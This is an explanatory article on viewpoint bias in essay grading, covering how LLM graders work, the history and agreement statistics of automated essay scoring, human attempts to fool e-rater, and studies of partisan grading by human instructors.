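# Viewpoint bias and chilling effects when language models grade human writing

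## What counts as viewpoint bias in a grade?

Viewpoint bias in grading is a difference in score caused by which side a writer takes on a disputed question, when the reasoning and the writing are equally good. Human markers have always been open to suspicion of this bias. So are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which now mark some school and university writing.

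Two students answer a prompt that asks whether the country should lower its voting age to 16. One argues for it and the other against. Each gives three reasons, cites a statistic, answers an objection and writes clean sentences. The first student gets 5 out of 6. The second gets 4 and concludes that the grader marked the essay down for its position.

That may be true, but a single missing point is weak evidence for it, because graders often disagree by that much. EdTech Chronicle's *CoGrader's Texas STAAR AI Grader Scores Essays Within One Point* (2026), a press release from a company that sells an AI essay grader, reports that two trained raters of Texas state tests gave exactly the same score only 63% to 75% of the time. To establish bias, someone has to show that the second student would have scored higher by arguing the other side equally well.

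### How an LLM grader works

An LLM grader is a large language model that scores or comments on human writing, usually using a rubric (a list of criteria and the points for each). *Authorship Drift* (2026), a study of people who write with AI help, includes a typical request, which is to grade an argument essay for AP English Language, an American school course with a national exam. The request includes the official rubric, which gives one point for the thesis, up to four for evidence and commentary, and one for sophistication. The model, gpt-5-nano, returned three whole numbers with a short justification for each, and one of the researchers reviewed the grades before finalising them.

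Developers fitted older scoring engines to large sets of essays that humans had already marked. A general-purpose model can grade without that step, so the wording of the request matters more. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) compares a short prompt that gives only the trait names and the scale with a long one that defines each trait and describes what every score level requires. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) reports an experiment on Estonian ninth-grade exam essays in which the model received each essay nine times, once per rubric category, and was told to explain its reasoning before giving a grade. If a request says little about what makes an argument good, the score has to rest more on what the model learned in training, and a preference for one side could affect the score without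 anyone having written it down.

LLM-as-judge is the broader practice of using a language model to evaluate any text, including text from other models. Findings about it don't necessarily apply to grading student essays.

### Where LLM graders are in use

Only a minority of American teachers use AI for grading or written feedback. Ipsos interviewed 545 teachers between 27 April and 5 May 2026 for its *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026). Of these, 62% had used AI in their work, and 15% of that group had used it for grading or written feedback, or about 9% of all teachers. Making quizzes and study guides was far more common. CoGrader, the company behind the Texas figures, says more than 100,000 teachers use its product. Its Texas tool uses the state's rubrics and scoring guides to return a score and feedback on a practice essay in about three seconds, and the teacher then decides what the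 student sees. *Solving marking at scale!* (2026), from the company No More Marking, reports that nearly half a million pieces of pupils' writing, mostly in England, have been assessed through a blend of human and AI judgement.

Workload explains much of the appeal of AI grading. Copeland (2026), in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, calculates that an instructor who marks 50 essays of 1,500 words and writes 200 words of feedback on each must read and write 85,000 words in total. British universities are testing whether software can do some of this work. Jisc, a non-profit that supports universities' digital infrastructure, describes a year-long trial of specialised marking tools and general assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini, begun in 2025, in *Insights from the AI in Marking and Feedback Pilot* (2026). Ten universities have been trying Graide, which drafts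 marks and feedback from rubrics and example essays for an academic to confirm, according to Times Higher Education's *AI marking trial ‘not looking to replace humans’* (2026). Tom Moule of Jisc told the magazine that AI marking of work that counts towards a degree was "a long way off". Instructure (2026), which makes the course platform Canvas, announced a grading assistant for all its customers from 18 April 2026, switched off by default.

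Admissions offices have gone further, using language models to score essays that help decide who gets a place. Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025) says that in the 2025–26 cycle, one human and one system built on a large language model score each essay on a 12-point scale, and a second human reads the essay if the scores differ by more than two points. The university had received 57,622 first-year applications the year before. Gecker (2025), in *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it*, reports that the system is expected to save at least 8,000 hours. College Board (2025) found that only 16% of colleges were considering automatic scoring of written application materials.

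Some AI marking falls outside the category. New Zealand's qualifications authority used automated scoring for its national literacy writing standard in May 2026. ClearPoint's *AI Literacy Marking Tool Assessment* (2026) describes the scorer as a DeBERTa-type model, a much smaller kind of language model that developers train for one job. According to the assessment, the system uses large language models to screen for unsafe content. Its results are therefore weak evidence of how a chatbot would grade an essay that a teacher gave it.

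In nearly all these schemes a person makes the final decision, but it is unclear how much protection this gives. Moule conceded that closer human checking uses up the time the software was meant to save. Virginia Tech's rule is good at catching large disagreements, but it would rarely catch an AI reader that took one point off every essay on one side of a question.

### Construct and construct-irrelevant variance

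A construct is the ability or quality that a test's makers want it to measure. The ACT, an American college admission test, includes an essay for which students read about a complex issue and three perspectives on it, then develop their own, which may be a fourth. Graders judge whether a student can state a perspective and relate it to another one, support ideas with reasoning and examples, organise them, and write standard English. The test maker says, "Your score will not be affected by the perspective you take on the issue," so by its own account, a student's position is not part of the construct.

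Construct-irrelevant variance means differences in scores that come from something the test is not supposed to measure, such as untidy handwriting in a history exam. When language models grade, phrasing can cause these differences. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), two models gave essays lower scores for informal or non-native phrasing, but gave mathematics answers near-perfect scores whatever the phrasing. Whether the lower essay scores are a fault depends on what the test is meant to measure. A penalty for faulty English is appropriate in New Zealand's literacy test, where one of the four rubric elements is "Accuracy", meaning grammar, punctuation and spelling, but it is mostly inappropriate in an essay about economics.

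Viewpoint bias is construct-irrelevant variance whose source is the position. Write *S(p, r, w)* for the average score that a grader gives to essays with position *p*, reasoning quality *r* and writing quality *w*. Then

viewpoint bias = *S*(for, *r*, *w*) − *S*(against, *r*, *w*),

with *r* and *w* the same on both sides. The average is there because individual scores are noisy, as the Texas raters show. The gap can also vary with *r*. A grader might treat excellent essays alike and take points only from mediocre ones on one side, in which case a test that used excellent essays alone would miss it.

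Bias about who the writer is needs a different test. The Hechinger Report covered a Stanford experiment in which researchers kept the essay fixed and varied what they told AI systems about the student's race or background, to see how the feedback changed. A test for viewpoint bias has to change the side the essay argues. A grader can pass one test and fail the other. Dong and Darr (2026), in *NZQA Automated Text Scoring (ATS) review*, checked New Zealand's scorer for fairness by gender, Māori and Pacific ethnicity, and a measure of socioeconomic disadvantage. They found no substantial differences between groups in how well the machine agreed with human markers. They did not compare essays by the position argued, so the result doesn't show whether the scorer has viewpoint bias.

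### Judging an argument without agreeing with it

All of this assumes that a grader can judge how good an argument is separately from whether its conclusion is right. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) calls the taxonomy that Henning Wachsmuth and colleagues published in 2017 the most commonly adopted one for argument quality. It has logical, rhetorical and dialectical dimensions.

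Logical quality, or cogency, is the closest to what people usually mean by good reasoning. *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (2020) defines a cogent argument as one whose premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient for it. Reasoning quality also means cogency in the definition of viewpoint bias. A reader can judge relevance and sufficiency without agreeing with the conclusion. Suppose the student who opposes votes at 16 writes that most 16-year-olds have not yet studied how parliament works. A reader who wants the lower age can still see that this premise is relevant but not sufficient, since plenty of adult voters never studied it either.

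Acceptability is harder to judge. If the premise is factual, the grader can look it up. But the same student might write that nobody should vote on taxes they don't pay, and most readers who reject that premise will also reject the conclusion. The best a grader can do is ask whether a reasonable person could hold the premise and whether the student has defended it, which is a looser standard than whether it is true.

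Rhetorical quality, or effectiveness, is the power to persuade an audience. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) breaks it into credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriateness of tone, and arrangement. A reader who disagrees with an essay can judge its clarity and arrangement about as well as one who agrees, but credibility and emotional appeal depend on who is reading. A grader who asks "did this persuade me?" therefore lets their own agreement with the essay affect the grade. It would be better to specify an audience, such as undecided voters, and judge how well the essay would persuade them.

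Dialectical quality, or reasonableness, is how far the argument helps to resolve the disagreement. Whether the student answered the counterarguments is easy to check fairly, although which objection seems most urgent depends somewhat on the grader's own view. Dialectical quality also includes whether the audience would accept the argument at all, which is probably the hardest criterion in the taxonomy to judge separately from the conclusion.

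Even specialists don't agree closely on the quality of an argument. In the data that *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (2020) uses, three experts scored 320 posts from debate websites, on 16 controversial topics, from 1 to 3 on each of 15 qualities. Although these experts had written the taxonomy of qualities themselves, their agreement ran from 0.26 for emotional appeal to 0.51 for overall quality, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* attributes such disagreements, including those about logic, partly to readers' life experiences, personality and values. This makes viewpoint bias hard to prove, because someone with opinions of their own must first judge that two opposing essays are equally well reasoned.

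### Fair and unfair penalties

A penalty is fair if the grader can describe the flaw without mentioning which side the essay takes, and would deduct the same number of marks for it on either side. This test works well for only some disputes over marks.

A false factual premise is the easiest case to judge. Suppose a student who opposes votes at 16 writes that no country allows them in national elections. The claim is false, because Austria lowered its voting age to 16 in 2007. An argument that rests on it has an unacceptable premise, so a lower score can be fair. How much lower depends on what the grade is meant to measure. ACT's list of abilities doesn't include factual accuracy, but accuracy would matter a good deal in a politics course. The penalty becomes viewpoint bias when the grader checks one side's facts more strictly, forgives an equal error on the other side, or treats a contested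 estimate as a plain mistake.

Bias is harder to identify when the evidence favors one side. A student who argues that childhood vaccines cause autism has very little sound research to draw on, so the essay will probably score badly for insufficient reasons, which is not bias. A raw gap between the average marks of "for" and "against" essays therefore doesn't prove bias by itself, since one side may have had better material, or stronger writers may have chosen it. Whether an essay's reasons are sufficient also depends on how much the student claims. Someone on the weaker side who concludes only that a question deserves more study needs less support than someone who claims to have proved the case, and should get credit for the restraint.

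The concept of viewpoint bias mostly doesn't apply to settled factual questions, because nobody can write an equally well-reasoned essay for the wrong answer. It applies best to questions that involve disputed values or mixed evidence, and the voting age involves both. But people disagree about which questions are settled. A grader that treats an open question as settled will mark down essays for one position and give weak evidence as the only reason in its comments. A student could not tell this apart from a fair mark by reading the comments alone.

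Some assignments prescribe a framework. A philosophy teacher may ask for a utilitarian assessment of lowering the voting age to 16, which means weighing the effects on everyone's welfare. A student who writes about rights instead has not done the assignment and can fairly lose marks, however good the essay. But students can reach either conclusion within the framework, and if two of them apply it equally well, the one who opposes the change should not score lower for doing so. Nor should a student have to believe in utilitarianism. If the assignment also fixes the side, as when a law student must write for the defence, any complaint is about the assignment rather than the grader.

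Most classroom prompts are looser. In Education Week's *Who's the Tougher Grader* (2025), a middle-school teacher asks whether people should ever wear pajamas in public and requires a claim, reasons and evidence, a counterexample and a conclusion. A student who leaves out the counterexample loses marks whichever side they argue. An LLM grader can apply such a requirement reliably only if the request includes it. A teacher who pastes in a generic rubric may get back a low mark for a student who followed the instructions exactly.

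A chilling effect occurs when people hold back lawful or permitted expression because they fear a penalty. Students who believe a grader favours one side may write for that side even if the grader does not favour it, so we need separate evidence to show that a grader is biased and that writers have changed what they say.

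## What did decades of automated essay scoring teach about checking a grader?

Researchers have tested machine graders against human ones since the 1960s, and developers still report the statistics from that work. The early programs did not understand the essays they scored. This was their main weakness, but it also meant they could hardly favour one side of a question, because they had almost no way to detect which side an essay took.

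### How the early systems scored

Ellis Page, an educational psychologist at the University of Connecticut, began Project Essay Grade in December 1964. He separated "trins", the intrinsic qualities that a reader cares about, from "proxes", the things a computer can count that tend to accompany them. For example, the share of uncommon words is a prox for apt word choice, which is a trin.

*Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (Page, 1967) describes the first trial, in which at least four teachers judged each of 272 essays by pupils in grades 8 to 12. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, and a computer measured 30 features of each one, called proxes, including commas, prepositions, spelling errors and essay length. A regression then weighted the proxes to best predict the teachers' scores. Variation in word length was the strongest single predictor,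 with a correlation of 0.53. All 30 proxes together reached 0.71, where 1 would be perfect prediction.

Page also fitted the weights on one set of 138 essays and used them to grade 138 others, which four teachers had also graded. The correlations between any two of the five graders, including the computer, ranged from 0.44 to 0.61, and Page published them in a table titled "Which One is the Computer?" The same 30 counts predicted teachers' ratings of creativity (0.71) about as well as their ratings of mechanics (0.69), although none of the counts measured an essay's ideas.

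ETS, the non-profit that runs the GRE admission test for American graduate schools, has used its own engine, e-rater, since 1999. Attali and Burstein (2006), in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, describe a version with ten features. Four are rates of errors in grammar, usage, mechanics and style. One, organisation, measures how far the essay falls short of a five-paragraph model with an introduction, three supported points and a conclusion, and another measures the average length of those parts. Two measure how rare and how long the words are. The last two compare the essay's vocabulary with that of earlier essays on the same prompt. The score is a weighted sum:

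score = *a* + *b*(*w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₀*z*₁₀)

Each *z* is a feature's value in standard deviations above or below the average, and each *w* is its weight. The constants *a* and *b* give the machine's scores the same average and spread as a human rater's. The weights usually came from a regression on human scores, though Attali and Burstein also let experts set them. Organisation and the length of an essay's parts generally had the largest weights.

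### What the engine could detect about a position

Neither Page's 30 proxes nor e-rater's first eight features record which side a writer took. Essays for and against voting at 16 can have the same error rate, number of paragraphs and average word length.

The vocabulary features are the exception. For each word in an essay, e-rater computes a weight,

*W* = (*F* / *F*max) × log(*N* / *n*),

where *F* is how often the word occurs in the essay, *F*max is the count for the essay's most frequent word, *N* is the number of training essays and *n* is the number of them that contain the word. Words that are frequent in this essay but rare elsewhere therefore count most. The engine does the same for the training essays at each score level and checks which level the new essay most resembles. If the top-scoring essays on the voting age mostly favoured the change, and so wrote more about "taxation"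 and "representation", an opponent's essay would look less like a 6. The effect would be weak, because the method ignores word order and opponents use many of the same words. On average the two features carried 15% of the weight.

On the GRE, ETS closed even this route by adopting a generic model that uses one set of weights for every prompt and leaves out both vocabulary features. ETS reports in a 2014 compendium of its GRE research that this hardly affected agreement with human raters. On essays that asked for the writer's view of an issue, the generic scores correlated 0.79 with a human rater's, compared with 0.80 for a model that included the vocabulary features. Barkaoui and Woodworth cite a similar result for Criterion, the classroom version of e-rater, where content accounted for 1% to 6% of the variance in scores.

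A regression fitted to human scores could still reproduce some of the raters' bias. Suppose the teachers who marked the training essays took half a point off every essay against votes at 16. The regression can reproduce that penalty only through the features it has. If those features are the same on both sides, it spreads the penalty evenly. All the essays then score about a quarter of a point low, and the regression treats the two sides more equally than the teachers did. But if opponents happened to use shorter words, the regression would put more weight on word length, which would pass part of the penalty on to opponents and to anyone else who uses short words.

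Page wanted a more capable grader than this. The 1967 paper sketches a complete system that would break an essay into its elementary propositions and compare them with those of a master essay. That makes sense for a history question with a correct answer. On a disputed question, the master essay would have to take a side or cover both, and a grader that could follow an argument could also penalise its conclusion. LLM graders can follow arguments and penalise conclusions without a master essay.

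### Measuring agreement

Page reported correlations, which show whether two graders rank essays similarly. A machine that scored every essay exactly two points below a human would still have a perfect correlation. Quadratic weighted kappa avoids this by comparing the scores themselves. It corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance, and it penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

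κ = 1 − Σ(*i* − *j*)²*O*ᵢⱼ / Σ(*i* − *j*)²*E*ᵢⱼ

Here *O*ᵢⱼ is the number of essays to which the human gave score *i* and the machine gave score *j*. *E*ᵢⱼ is the number expected if each grader gave out the same scores but matched them to essays at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose a human scores four essays 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a machine scores them 2, 4, 4 and 5. They differ on one essay by one point, so the squared differences add up to 1. The total expected by chance comes from pairing every human score with every machine score. The squared differences for those 16 pairs add up to 40, and four essays make only four pairs, so the expected total is a quarter of that, or 10. Kappa is 1 − 1/10 = 0.90. If the machine had given the second essay a 5, missing by two points, the observed total would be 4, the expected total 12, and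 kappa 0.67.

The standardised mean difference checks whether the machine is generous or harsh on average. It is the machine's average score minus the human's, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. In the first example, the machine's average is 3.75, the human's is 3.5, and the human scores have a standard deviation of about 1.1, so the standardised difference is about 0.2. Four essays are too few to support any conclusion, but the example shows that a machine can have an excellent kappa and still be too generous.

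In 2012, Williamson, Xi and Breyer proposed thresholds for accepting automated scores on high-stakes tests. *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) reports that these thresholds are still widely used. The subgroup row below comes from ETS's account of how it applied such guidelines to the GRE.

| Check | What it compares | Threshold |
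|---|---|---|
| Quadratic weighted kappa or correlation | Machine and human scores for the same essays | At least 0.70 |
| Degradation | Machine–human agreement and human–human agreement | No more than 0.10 lower |
| Standardised mean difference | Average machine and human scores, all essays | No more than 0.15 |
| Standardised mean difference by subgroup | The same averages within each group of test takers | No more than 0.10 |

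The figure of 0.70 is based on the squared correlation. At 0.70, the machine accounts for roughly half the variance in human scores (0.7² is about 0.5).

A machine can pass these checks and still be a poor grader. Attali and Burstein point out that a program measuring only essay length would agree with human raters almost as well as the raters agree with each other, but nobody would call it valid. Casabianca and colleagues mention a test item with a kappa of 0.86 and a standardised mean difference of 0.01. But they estimated that, in predicting the average score a very large number of raters would give, the machine reduced the squared error by only 25% compared with giving every response the same average mark.

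A machine's measured agreement with human graders also depends on which human score is used. In April 2012 Mark Shermis of the University of Akron presented a comparison of commercial engines with human graders, and the university announced "virtually identical levels of accuracy" in a press release quoted by Perelman (2024). But in four of the eight data sets, the official human score was the higher of two ratings whenever the raters disagreed. A machine could increase its agreement with the official scores on those sets just by rounding up.

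Agreement with human scores is still the usual evidence that an automated grader works. Measurement Incorporated, which now owns Project Essay Grade, relied on kappa, correlation and rates of exact and adjacent agreement when it tested the program on persuasive writing from Australia's national school tests. The Texas Education Agency (2024) lists exact agreement and kappa among its measures for the state's scoring engine.

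### Attempts to fool the engine

Ordinary essays can't show what happens when length and long words stop going along with good writing. In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) asked 27 writers to break that connection. The writers included linguistics professors, students and ETS's own assessment specialists, and all received a description of how e-rater worked. For each prompt, they tried to write one essay that e-rater would score too high and one that it would score too low. Two trained readers, who did not know what each writer intended, also scored the 63 essays.

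Of the 30 essays written to get too high a score from e-rater, 26 did, three of them by three points or more on a six-point scale. Only 10 of the 24 written to score too low succeeded. The most effective trick was to repeat the same paragraphs several times. Rambling and faulty logic also worked, as long as writers used relevant words and complex sentences. On these essays, the human readers' scores correlated 0.82 with each other, but e-rater's correlated only 0.42 and 0.37 with theirs. On ordinary GRE essays, e-rater agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. So a high kappa on one kind of essay may not hold for another.

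In 2014, Les Perelman, who taught writing at MIT, took the idea further by building the BABEL generator with three undergraduates. The program turns up to three keywords into pages of grammatical nonsense, such as "student is both inquisitive and tranquil". *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) reports that building it took four weeks of weekly meetings. Perelman submitted the essays to ETS's paid practice site for the GRE, and of the 38 that received scores, 16 got a 6, the top mark. All but two of those 16 were between 950 and 999 words long, just under the engine's limit.

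In an earlier test, which TIME described in 2012, Perelman blamed high tuition fees on greedy teaching assistants who receive private jets, and e-rater gave that essay the top score too. Premises that absurd make an essay's reasoning bad whichever side it takes, but e-rater did not detect the problem. It treated opposing positions alike because it didn't evaluate arguments at all, so this equal treatment does little to recommend it as a grader.

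ETS responded to its critics partly by fixing particular weaknesses in e-rater. Later versions flag repetitive essays and send them to a human. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, also built a flag for BABEL's output. Perelman answered that students can't run BABEL in an exam room but can learn to pad essays and memorise rare words, which the new flag would probably miss. He also noted that, in ETS's own data, the updated engine still gave a 4 to most of the nonsense essays on one task.

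ETS's better reply is that e-rater only checks the human rater's score on the GRE. If the two scores are within half a point, the human score stands; otherwise a second person reads the essay and ETS averages the two human scores. ETS accepts that clever nonsense can fool e-rater, but says a human reader would catch it. The drawback is the extra human scoring, which ETS expected 41% to 47% of essays to need. The half-point threshold is also much tighter than Virginia Tech's two-point rule for admissions essays.

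Bridgeman (2012), in *Why Bother with Research When We Have Common Sense?*, addresses the objection that a machine that can't judge thinking will never predict how someone does on a later essay marked by people. ETS has data from 5,950 people who took the GRE writing test twice. Scores from one human and e-rater on one occasion came within half a point of the human-marked result on the other for 77.7% of them, compared with 76.6% for scores from two humans, so e-rater added information about writing ability. In another ETS study, e-rater's scores correlated with expert grades for samples of the same students' coursework, but less strongly (0.24) than scores from one human reader (0.31) or two (0.38).

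Prediction of this kind depends on fluent writers also being good thinkers, and AI writing tools weaken that link. *AI-generated Essays* (Zhong, Hao and colleagues, 2024) finds limitations in e-rater when it scores essays that AI has written or heavily influenced. ETS explains that such essays can do very well on language features without strong reasoning.

### Comparing groups of writers

A scoring engine that does well on average may still misjudge some writers. *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays* (Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali, 2012) compared e-rater with human raters by gender, ethnicity and country. According to ETS's summary of the results, e-rater's scores on the GRE issue essays agreed with a human rater's better than two human raters' scores agreed with each other, in every American gender and ethnic group. But issue essays from mainland China averaged 3.74 from e-rater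 and 3.29 from human raters. On the GRE argument task, which asks test takers to assess the logic of a short argument, African American writers averaged about 3.3 from human raters and 3.1 from e-rater.

Essays from Taiwan showed a much smaller gap than those from mainland China, so the researchers doubted that language was the cause. They suggested that coaching schools in mainland China had students memorise long passages of correct, generic prose, which people recognise as off the point but e-rater does not. They did not test this explanation directly.

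ETS looked again at essays from 2009 and 2010, with a thousand responses to each of 101 issue prompts. E-rater met every overall criterion. But its average score for the 4,005 essays from mainland China was 0.68 standard deviations above the human average, nearly seven times the subgroup threshold. These writers made more language errors than average, but they wrote longer essays with more sophisticated words. Five expert raters rescored 90 of the issue essays with the largest disagreements, along with 313 argument essays from the groups of concern. ETS concluded that e-rater gave too little weight to language errors, too much to length and sometimes too little to content.

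The overall figures could not have shown this, because essays from mainland China made up about 4% of the sample, and an error of 0.45 points on each of them moves the overall average by less than 0.02 points. Errors can also cancel out in an average. In an earlier evaluation of more than 750,000 GRE essays, the generic model's standardised mean difference on the argument task averaged 0.02, but it exceeded the threshold of 0.15 on 37 of the 139 prompts.

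ETS found the gap because it knew where each test taker came from and chose to check for differences. Kwako and Ormerod (2024), in *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, took the same approach with XLNet, a language model they trained to score persuasive essays. The model did well on kappa, standardised mean difference and exact agreement. They then used the available records to compare scores by gender, race or ethnicity, and whether the writer was still learning English.

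### Consequences and washback

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at ETS, argued in a 1989 chapter titled "Validity" that a test is valid only for a particular interpretation and use of its scores. Judging that use requires examining its consequences, an idea often called consequential validity. For Messick, a bad outcome counts against validity only when it comes from a fault in the measurement. The test might pick up something it isn't meant to measure (construct-irrelevant variance) or omit an important part of what it is meant to measure. If fewer students from one school pass because the school taught them badly, the test may be working properly.

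Some specialists objected, including James Popham, who argued in 1997 that consequences matter but that treating them as part of validity confuses whether a score is accurate with whether people use it wisely. The dispute matters little for viewpoint bias, because a score that depends on the writer's position is inaccurate under either definition. Williamson, Xi and Breyer sided with the broader approach, listing consequences for the whole population and for subgroups among the evidence that should support automated scoring, along with agreement, links to independent measures, and how well the scores generalise across tasks.

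One such consequence is washback, the influence of a test on what people teach, learn and write. Perelman writes that "what is tested becomes what is taught" and predicts that if machines mark important exams, teachers will have to drill word lists and show students how to inflate their prose. Part of this danger predates machine scoring. Perelman recalls a batch of placement essays from Brooklyn College, described in 1983, in which writer after writer had used "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order in every paragraph. Human readers spotted the coaching at once, but an engine that counts connecting words would have rewarded it.

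The coaching schools in mainland China may be a real case of washback, if the researchers' guess about memorised passages is right. Even then, the schools may have been preparing students for any essay exam, since people gave the final GRE scores. Neither case involves the position an essay takes, but coaches could just as easily recommend whichever side they believed a grader preferred.

### High agreement and a hidden error

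The same statistics could hide viewpoint bias. For example, human readers might score 400 essays on lowering the voting age, half for and half against, and give equal numbers of 2s, 3s, 4s and 5s on each side. A machine might then copy their scores, except that at every score level it adds a point to half of the essays in favour and takes a point off half of those against.

Every machine score is within one point of the human score, and half match exactly, which is about as often as the two readers in the *Stumping E-Rater* study matched each other. Kappa is 0.83, well above the threshold. The overall standardised mean difference is exactly zero because the gains on one side cancel the losses on the other. Yet an essay in favour now scores, on average, one point more than an equally good essay against.

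Sorting the essays by side would expose the problem. The standardised mean difference between machine and human scores would be about +0.45 for one side and −0.45 for the other, far beyond the subgroup threshold of 0.10. This check would work even if stronger writers had chosen one side, because the human and the machine mark the same essays.

None of the studies described here reports results sorted this way. Powers and colleagues grouped essays by whether the writer was trying to gain or lose marks, and Bridgeman and colleagues grouped them by who the writer was. Page mentions that Jack Hiller used word lists to measure "opinionation" and found that more opinionated essays tended to get lower marks, but the lists measured how opinionated an essay sounded, regardless of which opinion it expressed.

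ETS came closest in a study of 17,356 essays on new versions of the GRE tasks. In one version, test takers read two competing positions and explained which was nearer to their own. On the 2,087 essays written for that version, the average e-rater score was only 0.06 standard deviations above the average human score. ETS combined both positions in that figure, so it can't show whether either side did better. A breakdown by side would probably have shown a small gap, because e-rater had so little access to a writer's position, but that prediction gives no reassurance about an LLM grader.

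Even comparing human and machine scores separately for each side could mislead, because it treats the human score as correct. If human readers and the machine both took a point off essays against votes at 16, the difference between their scores would be zero on each side. If only the humans took the point off, the machine would wrongly appear biased. Finding a bias that both share requires essays that differ only in the position they argue.

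## Do human graders reward positions they share?

A language model with a small viewpoint bias could still be fairer than the teacher it replaces, so any test of an LLM grader needs a human baseline. Most research on viewpoint bias in human grading comes from American universities, where professors lean left and conservative students have long complained about their marks. Experiments have found little sign of political favouritism, although they did not all test the same thing.

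### Experiments on partisan grading

In *Fair and Balanced?* (2015), Musgrave and Rom had instructors grade answers to political essay questions. The answers argued strongly for either the Republican or the Democratic Party, and the researchers described the student as a Democrat or a Republican. In *Do professors favor liberal students?* (2024), Woodzicka, Boudreau and Hayne list this among the studies in which liberal instructors did not mark conservative students down or liberal students up. Musgrave and Rom's study comes closer to testing viewpoint bias than the other human studies described here, because the essays themselves took sides.

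Woodzicka and colleagues suspect that such an obvious manipulation makes graders more cautious. An instructor who reads a partisan essay whose writer is labelled a Republican can guess what the researchers are testing, and may take more care to be fair than with ordinary coursework. An essay supporting the Republicans also can't have the same content as one supporting the Democrats, so equal marks show equal treatment only if the two essays were equally good.

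Their own experiment used a new design with a subtler cue. They showed 98 professors (73 liberal and 25 conservative) a short profile of a student called Olivia O'Connor and asked them to rate the logic of something she had written from 1 to 6. Only the photograph varied. In one version Olivia had pink streaks in her hair, a nose ring and a crocheted top, and in the other she had a bun and wore pearls. The professors judged the pink-haired student to be more liberal, so the cue worked, although they placed the other one near the middle rather than on the right. Neither the photograph nor the professor's own politics significantly affected the logic ratings.

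The sample was too small to rule out a modest bias. If about half the professors saw each photograph, the margin of error on the difference in ratings was roughly a third of a point either way. The 25 conservative professors rated the logic 0.61 points higher when the student wore pearls (4.17 against 3.56). Woodzicka and colleagues call this marginally significant, with a p-value of 0.075, but that matches a one-sided test. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.5 points, which includes both no bias and a very large one.

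All the professors read the same text, an argument for keeping the dining halls open 24 hours a day. The experiment therefore tested whether professors favour a student who looks liberal, but not whether they favour an essay they agree with. A professor who ignores a student's appearance could still find an essay against abortion less logical than an equally good one for it.

Experiments that disguise what they are testing can detect bias in human graders. David Quinn, an education researcher, gave teachers identical writing samples that appeared to come from either a Black or a white child. The teachers were 4.7 percentage points more likely to rate the white child's writing at or above grade level, according to The Hechinger Report. In *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading*, Quinn reports that the bias seemed weaker when teachers had specific grading criteria in advance, and that teachers'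 measured racial attitudes did not predict it. If political bias works the same way, asking graders about their politics would be a poor way to find the biased ones, and the risk of bias would be highest on assignments without specific grading criteria.

### Students' politics and their grades

University records cover far more students than an experiment can, but they show only who got which grades. Kemmelmeier, Danielson and Basten (2005), in *What's in a grade?*, followed 3,890 students at a large American public university for four years. Before their first semester, the students placed themselves on a five-point scale from far left to far right. The researchers compared students with similar test scores and family backgrounds.

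In a group of fields that included sociology, cultural anthropology and women's studies, students' politics had almost no link with their grades. Conservatives averaged 0.02 grade points less than liberals (95% confidence interval about −0.12 to +0.08). In economics and business, conservatives averaged 0.30 points more (about 0.10 to 0.50), roughly the difference between a B and a B+. These are first-semester estimates, and neither changed significantly over the four years.

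Kemmelmeier and colleagues think it extremely unlikely that business professors favour conservatives. Instructors in large courses rarely know their students' politics, and many use multiple-choice tests, which leave little room for a grader's opinions. If instructors were marking liberals down, the grade gap should have been wider in classes of under 50, where people get to know each other, but it was about the same.

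The researchers also compared each student's grades across the two kinds of course, using 857 students who took both in the same year. Being conservative was still associated with higher grades in economics and business but not in the other courses. General ability can't explain that difference, but interest can, since conservatives may care more about business and work harder at it. The paper's most dramatic figure, a gap of one and a half letter grades by the fourth year, is based on nine students.

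Course choice can create a grade gap between political groups even when graders are fair. When Kemmelmeier and colleagues did not account for which courses students took, more conservative students had slightly lower grades overall. The difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for this, because conservatives more often chose economics and business, where marking was tougher. Writing quality is harder to adjust for. The researchers adjusted for SAT scores, but the SAT of the late 1990s had no essay, so two students with the same score could write very differently. If one political group wrote better, fair graders would give it higher marks.

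A later national survey found a small gap in the other direction. Maranto, Woessner and Thompson analysed answers, including self-reported grades, from more than 7,200 students. *Study Snapshot* (2019), a summary from the American Educational Research Association, puts the most liberal student 0.16 points above the most conservative on a seven-point scale, all else equal. But conservatives had done better than predicted in high school. The researchers suggest that high schools reward conformity and colleges reward creativity, though they don't rule out bias.

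One detail in the survey looks more like bias. Students who opposed abortion had higher grades than others in high school, and this advantage shrank most in the humanities and social sciences but grew in the natural sciences. Biased essay marking could produce that pattern, because grades in the humanities depend more on a grader's judgement, but so could differences in which subjects students enjoy. Woessner admitted in Pacific Standard's *No, Professors Aren’t Discriminating Against Conservative Students* that the team had "to engage in speculation" about the cause.

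*Partisan Grading* (Bar and Zussman, 2012) used voter registration records to compare the grades given by Republican and Democratic professors at an elite American university. Compared with Democrats, Republicans distributed grades less equally and gave Black students lower grades relative to white students. Woodzicka and colleagues cite this paper as evidence that liberal instructors don't favour liberal students, but differences in grades by students' race don't show how professors treat students' opinions.

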